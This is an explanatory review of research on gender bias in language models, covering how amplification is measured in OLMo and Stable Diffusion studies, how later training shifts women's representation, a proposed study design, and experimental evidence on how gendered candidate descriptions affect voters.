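Researchers measure amplification in several ways, which can give conflicting answers. For each occupation, Thaler and colleagues took women's share of the gendered texts a model wrote and subtracted their share in Dolma, OLMo 7B's training text. On average, women's share was 8.5 percentage points lower in the base model's output than in Dolma. It was 10.5 points higher for the version trained on sample answers, and 27.1 points higher for the version also trained on ranked answers.

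This measure shows which way a model has shifted, but it can hide exaggeration. If nurses went from 80% women to 90% and carpenters from 20% to 10%, the average change would be zero even though both stereotypes had become stronger.

Seshadri and colleagues measured the distance from an even split instead. With G as the percentage of women in the output and T as the percentage in the training data, their formula is:

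Amplification = |G - 50| - |T - 50|

Nurses and carpenters would now each score 10 points. But an occupation that went from 30% women to 70% would score zero, even though its majority switched from men to women. Seshadri and colleagues excluded occupations whose majority switched.

Neither formula suits descriptions of named politicians, whose gender is already fixed. For them, one can calculate how many times as likely a word is for a woman as for a man, first in the model's output and then in its training text, and divide the first figure by the second:

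Amplification ratio = [p(w | women) / p(w | men)] in the output ÷ [p(w | women) / p(w | men)] in the training text

A ratio above 1 means amplification. Here is an invented example for "blonde", with uses per 100,000 descriptors of each gender:

| Text | Uses for women | Uses for men | Times as likely for women | Difference in uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | 120 | 30 | 4 | 90 |
| Model A | 400 | 50 | 8 | 350 |
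| Model B | 40 | 5 | 8 | 35 |

Both models have an amplification ratio of 8/4, or 2. But "blonde" appears less often in Model B's output than in the training text, and the difference in uses is smaller too. Model B could be a chat model with a bland style that rarely mentions anyone's looks. It is more biased than its training text when measured by the ratio but less biased when measured by the difference, so researchers should report both.

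The ratio is also uncertain when words are rare. If each text has 100,000 descriptors for each gender, the standard error of the ratio's logarithm for Model A is roughly √(1/120 + 1/30 + 1/400 + 1/50), which gives a 95% interval for the ratio from about 1.2 to 3.3. For Model B, the interval runs from about 0.7 to 5.5, so its apparent amplification could be due to chance.

Differences in counting can also create apparent amplification. Thaler and colleagues counted gendered words sentence by sentence in the training text. In the models' output, they classified whole passages and discarded those containing both masculine and feminine words. If 70% of the gendered words were masculine and each passage contained two, chosen independently, discarding the mixed passages would raise the masculine share to 84%. Real passages are often about one person, so the effect is probably much smaller, but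 it could explain some of the base model's apparent amplification.

### When the prompt differs from the training text

The image captions show how much the prompt matters. Seshadri and colleagues studied Stable Diffusion, which creates pictures from written descriptions, using prompts such as "A photo of the face of an engineer" for 62 occupations. They compared the share of women in its pictures with the share in the photographs it had learned from:

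| Training photographs compared | Average amplification |
|---|---|
| Any photograph whose caption names the occupation | 12.6 points |
| Those whose captions don't state gender | 8.7 points |
| Those whose captions most resemble the prompt | 6.8 points |
| Those that meet both conditions | 4.4 points |

When the researchers used the original captions as prompts, amplification fell to 0.7 points, partly because many captions stated the person's gender and the model almost always followed it. Amplification was 2.1 points for captions that didn't state gender. Most of the apparent amplification therefore came from comparing short, vague prompts with detailed captions.

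The politicians experiment may have a similar problem, because adjectives seldom come directly before a politician's name in ordinary English text. The researchers kept the most probable adjectives, however improbable they were compared with other words. The lists may therefore reflect unusual kinds of writing in which adjectives do appear there, and "blonde" could be more strongly associated with women in such writing than in most political text.

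### What later training changes

If a chat model rarely calls a woman minister "blonde", instruction training may have removed the habit. Data filtering could also be the cause, because developers usually filter web text before training, and a filter against sexual or abusive pages could remove much of the writing about women's looks. Chat models may also use fewer adjectives for everyone, as the base models in the study of news writing did.

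Outsiders can't separate these causes in a closed model. Stanford University's *Researchers uncover AI bias against older working women* describes a study in which ChatGPT wrote more than 34,500 résumés and portrayed women as younger and less experienced than men. Douglas Guilbeault, one of the researchers, thinks the causes are probably complex. The secrecy around training methods makes the causes nearly impossible to trace.

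Because OLMo 7B is an open model, Thaler and colleagues could examine the text used in its later training. In the sample answers, 61% of the gendered words that appeared with occupations were masculine. In the ranked answers, the preferred ones had a smaller average gender imbalance (12.8%) than the rejected ones (20.4%), though both leaned towards men. The team suggests that this more balanced text increased the number of women in the output. But text that leans towards men doesn't easily explain why the final model over-represented women in most occupations. Some of the change may come from the prompts, because the base model continued unfinished sentences while the later versions answered requests for a description.

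*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) found a similar shift in the newer OLMo 3. Four versions of the model, from the base model to the fully trained one, wrote 19,200 short narratives about people in 15 occupations, half of them from prompts that left out the person's gender. Hoyle also led the book study, and Stańczak led the politicians experiment.

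For those, the odds that the model would write about a woman were 2.3 times the base model's after training on sample answers, 2.8 times after training on ranked answers, and 3.1 times after a last stage that rewarded correct answers to tasks a program can check. An odds ratio of 3.1 would raise the share of women from 50% to about 76%, or from 10% to about 26%. The confidence intervals for the three stages overlap heavily, so the increase over the base model is much more certain than the increase from one later stage to the next.

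The sample answers again do not explain the shift. They contained 7.7% more feminine words than masculine ones, a surplus that Gadhia and colleagues consider too small to account for it, and most of their mentions of the 15 occupations were masculine.

In the other half of the narratives, the prompt stated the person's gender, which a politician's name usually indicates. The base model's text presented women slightly more favourably than men. After further training, the text was less favourable to both, but the drop was smaller for women. The overall drop may reflect the different prompts used for the base and later versions, but the gap between women and men is harder to explain that way because both had the same prompts at each stage. The researchers did not count individual adjectives, so the study can't show whether words like "warm" became more or less gendered.

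Later training seems to have a much larger effect on how often women appear than on which occupations go with which gender. In OLMo 3's narratives, carpenters and mechanics remained the least likely to be women. *From Structured Prompts to Open Narratives* (Chen, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) found the same in six chat models. Women were at least 80% of the main characters in 58 of 100 occupations, and men in only five. Yet the order of the occupations, from most to least male, matched people's stereotypes fairly well (rank correlations of 0.63 to 0.73). For every model, it matched them better than it matched US employment figures (0.55 to 0.66). *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) also found that instruction training raised scores for expertise without substantially changing the order of demographic groups.

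Other comparisons of base and instruction-tuned models disagree about whether the training reduces bias:

- In *Colombian Waitresses y Jueces canadienses* (2025), which tested job recommendations, instruction-tuned versions of Llama models had much less gender bias than the base versions.
- *SPAGBias* (2026) found that the base version of Llama 3 associated every public space it tested with men. The tuned version associated some of them with women, but was still far from neutral.
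- *GG-BBQ* (2025) found no clear trend on a German test of gender bias, and one tuned model was more biased than its base version.

The disagreement may arise partly because many preferences depend on the wording of the prompt. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, tested this with 4,442 requests for an arbitrary choice, such as naming a random butterfly. They made each request 30 times directly and then put it in 30 everyday situations, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation. Across four models, only about a quarter of the strong preferences persisted after the rewording.

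In OLMo 3, the base model had strong preferences that survived rewording on 9.8% of the requests, and the fully trained model had them on 12.6%. Strong preferences that did not survive rewording rose from 8.0% to 38.9% of the requests. The study isn't about gender, but if gendered descriptions behave similarly, a difference is more likely to come from later training if it appears under only one prompt, and from the base model if it persists across many.

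### A design that could separate the causes

A model like OLMo 3 would allow a much more decisive test, because its training text is searchable and its developers have released a version from each stage of training. Researchers could start by pairing each woman in politics with a man from the same party, decade and level of office who is about as famous, measuring fame by the number of training documents that mention each name. Some women would have no good match, especially in periods when few women held office, so the results would mostly describe recent politicians.

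The human and model texts should be of the same type, such as short encyclopedia biographies. Each version of the model could continue the opening sentence of the human biography. Base and chat models would then get the same prompt, and that prompt would resemble their training text. The opening should not draw attention to gender, since *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) found that most models often changed their choice of pronouns when the prompt made clear that the task was about gender.

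A model might simply recite a Wikipedia article from its training text. To check for this, the researchers could add politicians who took office after that text was collected and give the model a list of facts about each.

These lists also let researchers swap names. The model would write one biography of "Anna" and another of "Andrew" from identical facts, so any consistent difference must come from the names or pronouns. Each version needs many names, because a single name can have effects unrelated to gender. Well-known politicians don't suit this test, since a model may identify them from the facts alone.

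One program should then extract the descriptors from the human biographies, the model's biographies and the training text. One group of people should sort all the descriptors by hand into categories that include looks, family, profession and political belief, without knowing which source each came from. If each biography contained about 20 descriptors, collecting the 100,000 descriptors per gender in the "blonde" example would require 5,000 biographies of women and 5,000 of men.

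Different results would point to different causes:

| Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The gap disappears after matching women with similar men | Who held office |
| The gap remains after random shuffling of the genders | The scoring method |
| Swapping the name changes the descriptors | A learned association with gender |
| The base model has the gap, but the chat model does not | Later training |
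| The gap is large in the raw web text but small in the filtered text and the base model | Filtering |
| The gap is larger in the base model than in similar training text | Amplification |

More than one of these could be true at once. To find out which texts an association came from, the researchers would have to change the training texts and retrain the model. For example, they could remove words about looks from passages about women in politics in one run, and from passages about other women in another. If only the second change made "blonde" rarer beside politicians' names, the model had been applying a general pattern about women to politicians. The researchers would need to repeat each run, because Nadkarni and colleagues got different results even when they retrained a model on the same text in the same order.

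## What such descriptions do to voters

In experiments with news stories, voters mostly respond to a story about a female candidate much as they do to the same story about a man. Exceptions include stories about a candidate's looks, children or caring personality, which mostly hurt women. No published experiment appears to have tested this with candidate descriptions written by a language model.

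### Fifty experiments on news

*Gender differences and similarities in news media effects on political candidate evaluations* (Rohrbach, Aaldering and Van der Pas, 2023) combines 50 experiments involving more than 23,000 participants in total. In a typical experiment, each participant reads a story about either a female or a male candidate and then rates that candidate. Some versions of the story mention a detail such as the candidate's attractiveness, and others leave it out.

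The researchers searched academic databases, including three that cover unpublished work, and found 1,107 records. They also checked the references of relevant records and asked other scholars for suggestions. To be included, a study had to be an experiment that compared a woman with a man in politics, varied something journalists decide, and measured how participants rated the candidate. This ruled out studies of advertisements, press releases and candidates' own posts. The 50 experiments came from 39 publications.

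They supplied 671 comparisons, which the researchers expressed on a common scale called Hedges' g:

g ≈ (average rating of women - average rating of men) / standard deviation of the ratings

A negative g means participants rated the man higher. Across all 671 comparisons, g was 0.06, a negligible difference in women's favour, with a 95% credible interval (the range that probably contains the true value) from -0.08 to 0.20.

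The researchers also calculated Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another. For stories about "masculine" issues such as defence or the economy, the data fitted equal support for women and men about 11 times better than unequal support. A factor above 10 is strong evidence. Positive stories and stories about personal problems also had similar effects for women and men.

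### Where women lose out

These are the main exceptions. The last column shows how many times better the data fit a real difference than no difference.

| Story about | What participants rated | g | 95% interval | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks, neutral mention | Vote preference | -0.58 | -0.90 to -0.26 | 2.5 |
| Looks, positive mention | Vote preference | -0.37 | -0.63 to -0.10 | 12.5 |
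| Candidate's children | Viability | -0.44 | -0.96 to 0.07 | 2 |
| Communal traits ("caring") | Viability | -0.24 | -0.33 to -0.14 | 167 |
| Negative tone | Vote preference | -1.01 | -1.77 to -0.43 | 8 |
| Scandal | Vote preference | 0.23 | 0.13 to 0.34 | 50 |
| Candidate attacking an opponent | Vote preference | 0.67 | 0.07 to 1.28 | 2 |

Viability covers a candidate's chances of winning, qualifications and likely effectiveness in office. Vote preference covers measures from hypothetical votes to general favourability, so none of these figures measures a change in vote share.

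Suppose one participant has read a compliment about a woman candidate's looks and another has read the same compliment about a man. If ratings follow a bell curve, a g of -0.37 means the woman would get the higher rating about 40% of the time, instead of the 50% expected if there were no difference. For the effect of communal traits on viability, the figure comparable to 40% is about 43%.

The result on communal traits is the most certain. Rohrbach and colleagues explain it with role congruity theory, the idea that people expect leaders to be forceful and women to be caring, so a story that stresses a woman's caring side makes her seem less suited to office. But such stories did not produce a gap in vote preference. Participants apparently doubted the woman's prospects but were no less willing to support her.

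The evidence on looks is less consistent. Neutral mentions have the larger effect and an interval further from zero, yet their Bayes factor is much weaker, which is hard to reconcile. The researchers wrote in The Conversation that any coverage of a woman's attractiveness, whether positive, neutral or negative, hurt her with voters. But their estimate for negative remarks is in the opposite direction (0.27) and is too uncertain to support either conclusion.

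The largest effect in the table, for negative tone, comes from two experiments that used an immersive simulated campaign, both reported in the same publication. The evidence for the result on children is weak, and its interval includes zero. The researchers also examined dozens of combinations of story and rating, so one or two of the weaker exceptions may be due to chance.

The statistic g measures the gap between a woman and a man who received the same kind of coverage. It doesn't subtract any gap that would have existed without that coverage, so it also doesn't isolate the story's effect. The near-zero overall average makes a large pre-existing gap unlikely, but individual experiments could still have had one.

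These categories fit "blonde", which describes looks, and "warm", which is a communal trait. They fit "divorced" less well, because the family result concerns children, and no category covers labels such as "capitalist". "Warm" may deserve more attention than "blonde", because GPT-5 used more communal words for women job seekers and the evidence that such words lower a woman's perceived viability is strong.

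### From a model's word to a vote

Applying these results to language models requires several assumptions. The first is that models describe politicians with such descriptors in ordinary use, which nobody has measured directly for current chat models.

The second is that voters read the descriptions. In a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 13% got news from chatbots. Many more people see model-written text in search results, where 60% of Americans report reading AI summaries, according to ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026). But in Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a poll of 1,000 US adults, 56% said they never used chatbots for information about politics, and 63% were uncomfortable using one to help choose a candidate.

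Even voters who ask a language model about candidates may get little description of them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on a Democrat who asked Claude how to help keep a Republican out of the final round of the Los Angeles mayoral race. Claude recommended voting for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over Nithya Raman, a city council member. This was tactical advice about two women, and it may not have relied on adjectives describing either of them.

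The third assumption is that people react to a model's words as they do to a journalist's. They might trust a chatbot less, or take its answer as neutral. Its presentation may matter too. In four experiments with 2,774 US adults, *Humanlike AI Can Strengthen Women's Belief in Sexist Stereotypes* found that politically conservative women considered a chatbot's stereotype about gender and mathematics more accurate when the chatbot had lifelike features. Liberal women and conservative men did not show this effect.

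Finally, the ratings people give in an experiment have to carry over to how they vote. Rohrbach and colleagues say it is unclear how far their results hold in real campaigns, and most of the experiments they combined were about the United States.

### The nearest experiments with AI

Several experiments show that AI can affect voters, but they don't test gendered wording. The Star's *Studies* (2025), a news report, describes experiments in which openly partisan chatbots moved Trump supporters almost four points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* reports a test of a nonpartisan AI voter guide on 2,474 eligible voters. People who used the guide chose candidates closer to their own policy preferences than people who relied on their usual sources did. In *Chatbot-Driven Voting Aid Applications Increase Knowledge about Party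 Positions*, a chatbot taught young adults where parties stood but had weaker effects on which party they preferred.

Some research on gender and candidates has used language models in place of voters. *Algorithmic Electability* had six models judge 18 candidate profiles, producing 540 evaluations. The evaluations show how models rate candidates but leave open how people respond to what models write.

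The most closely related study is about hiring. Liu, Lee and Bai (2026), in *Writing with AI Can Reduce Gender Bias in Hiring Evaluations*, asked 672 people to assess two applicants for a job as a financial analyst, "Jennifer" and "John". An AI writing assistant suggested phrases as they wrote. The phrases for John were always neutral, while those for Jennifer were neutral, stereotypically feminine ("supportive") or stereotypically masculine ("analytical").

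Participants accepted about three-quarters of the suggestions. Compared with neutral phrases, feminine ones made Jennifer seem warmer and friendlier but less technically skilled. Masculine ones made her seem less warm, and fewer participants expected to enjoy working with her.

The effect on decisions was smaller. With feminine phrases, 39.7% of participants gave Jennifer the job, compared with 41.5% with neutral phrases and 44.6% with masculine ones, and these differences could easily be due to chance. On average, participants offered her $671 less than John with feminine phrases, $984 less with neutral ones and $356 less with masculine ones. The gap was statistically significant except with masculine phrases. Liu and colleagues conclude that masculine phrases eliminated the pay gap, but they tested each gap separately, which doesn't establish that the phrases changed it. The gap was also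 narrower with feminine phrases than with neutral ones, when it should have been wider if feminine wording lowered Jennifer's pay.

This resembles the effect of communal traits in news, which changed impressions more clearly than choices. But Liu's participants used the words in their own assessments and could see those assessments while rating the applicants. Someone who skims a chatbot's answer about a senator may be less affected.

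*Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (September 2026) calls for experiments on whether exposure to models with different biases changes how people judge women and men. A simple version for politicians would show participants versions of one model-written profile that differ only in the name and a few descriptors. Half the profiles should also state the candidate's party, to test whether the descriptors still matter when voters know it.

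### Could the pattern feed itself?

Model-written text may also influence later models. If a model calls women politicians "warm" more often than it does men, and websites publish its text, developers may train the next model on that text. The next model could then learn a stronger association and reproduce it in its own writing.

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tested such a loop with biographies of people in 28 professions. They first trained a small model on 27,752 human-written biographies. In one version, the model received the opening of each biography and wrote the rest, so about half of each new text was its own. They then trained the model on these texts and repeated the process five times.

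After each round, the researchers asked the model to identify professions from human-written biographies and scored how much its accuracy differed between women and men. The score rose from 13.2 to 19.4. The model became relatively better at recognising nurses who were women and professors who were men, so the loop strengthened existing associations.

The results were less consistent when the model wrote whole biographies after seeing three examples. The score rose to 18.8 in the second round but fell back to 13.5 by the fifth, almost where it had started. By then the model was also doing much worse on a general knowledge test, so its answers may have been getting worse for everyone. When the researchers began each round with a fresh copy of the original model, the score ended at about 18 or 19 with both ways of writing.

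In *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data*, Kattamuri, Vats and colleagues (2025) had a model write new instructions based on its earlier ones for three generations, and found that bias did not always grow. On one measure, bias rose when the starting instructions had little of it (from 0.08 to 0.11) and fell when they had a lot (from 0.27 to 0.20), which suggests that the text was moving towards a level of bias particular to the model. A second measure, which counted stereotyped pairings of pronouns and jobs, rose when the starting bias was low and barely changed when it was high. The team never retrained the model, so the study does not show how bias changes when a model is trained on its own output.

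Both studies used small models and were about occupations. Developers of large models also filter their data and mix in a lot of human writing. Earlier research cited by Proskurina and colleagues found that enough human text can prevent or limit the general decline in quality caused by training on model output, but that finding doesn't show whether human text also limits bias.

Filters can't easily remove a model's influence once people have adopted its wording. In *Contaminated Collaboration*, 123 students wrote career plans for invented graduates with no AI, a neutral model or a model instructed to follow gender stereotypes. The share of agentic sentences (those about acting and achieving) was higher in plans for men than in plans for women by 24 percentage points with the biased model, 12 points without AI and 3 points with the neutral model.

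So model-written text could also weaken a stereotype. The evidence is thin, because each group had only about 20 essays per gender, and the difference between 12 and 3 points could well be due to chance. The influence of the biased model is much clearer, though few people would deliberately use a model with such instructions to write about a politician.

### How much harm

The case for concern is that small effects add up. As an invented example, suppose that 10% of a million voters read a model-written profile of a woman candidate, a fifth of the profiles mention her looks, and 2% of the people who read those switch to her opponent. Those 400 people change the margin by 800 votes, enough to decide a very close race. A few models also answer questions for millions of people, so their slants are less likely to cancel out than those of many different newspapers.

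Rohrbach and colleagues report that journalists write more about the looks and families of women in politics than those of men, and that voters then hold this against the women. If language models copy this coverage, their descriptions may also hurt women with voters.

The opposing case is that descriptors matter less than whom the text covers, which party they belong to and whether they already hold office. States United found that ChatGPT gave incomplete lists of candidates in nearly 90% of its tests on races for governor. Being left out of an answer hurts a candidate more than being called "warm". Van der Pas and Aaldering found that women in politics already get less news coverage than men in countries with proportional representation. Search engines can add to such differences. *Campaigning through the lens of Google* (Rohrbach, Makhortykh and Sydorova, 2025) found that Google gave news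 sources less priority in results about women candidates in the 2023 Swiss elections.

Saltzer and McGrath (2022) describe evidence that Democratic and Republican voters differ in their preference for women candidates. Chatbots can also favour particular parties. When researchers asked several chatbots to advise fictitious Danish voters, some never gave certain established parties as a first choice, according to a 2026 announcement from the University of Copenhagen. Never being a chatbot's first choice would probably harm a woman standing for one of those parties more than any adjective used to describe her.

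The second case seems stronger for most elections. Voters usually know a candidate's party, and often her record, before they read a model's description of her, and most of the news experiments found no disadvantage for women even from a full story. The first case is more plausible in primaries and local races, where party labels don't separate the candidates and a short AI summary may be much of what a voter reads about them.
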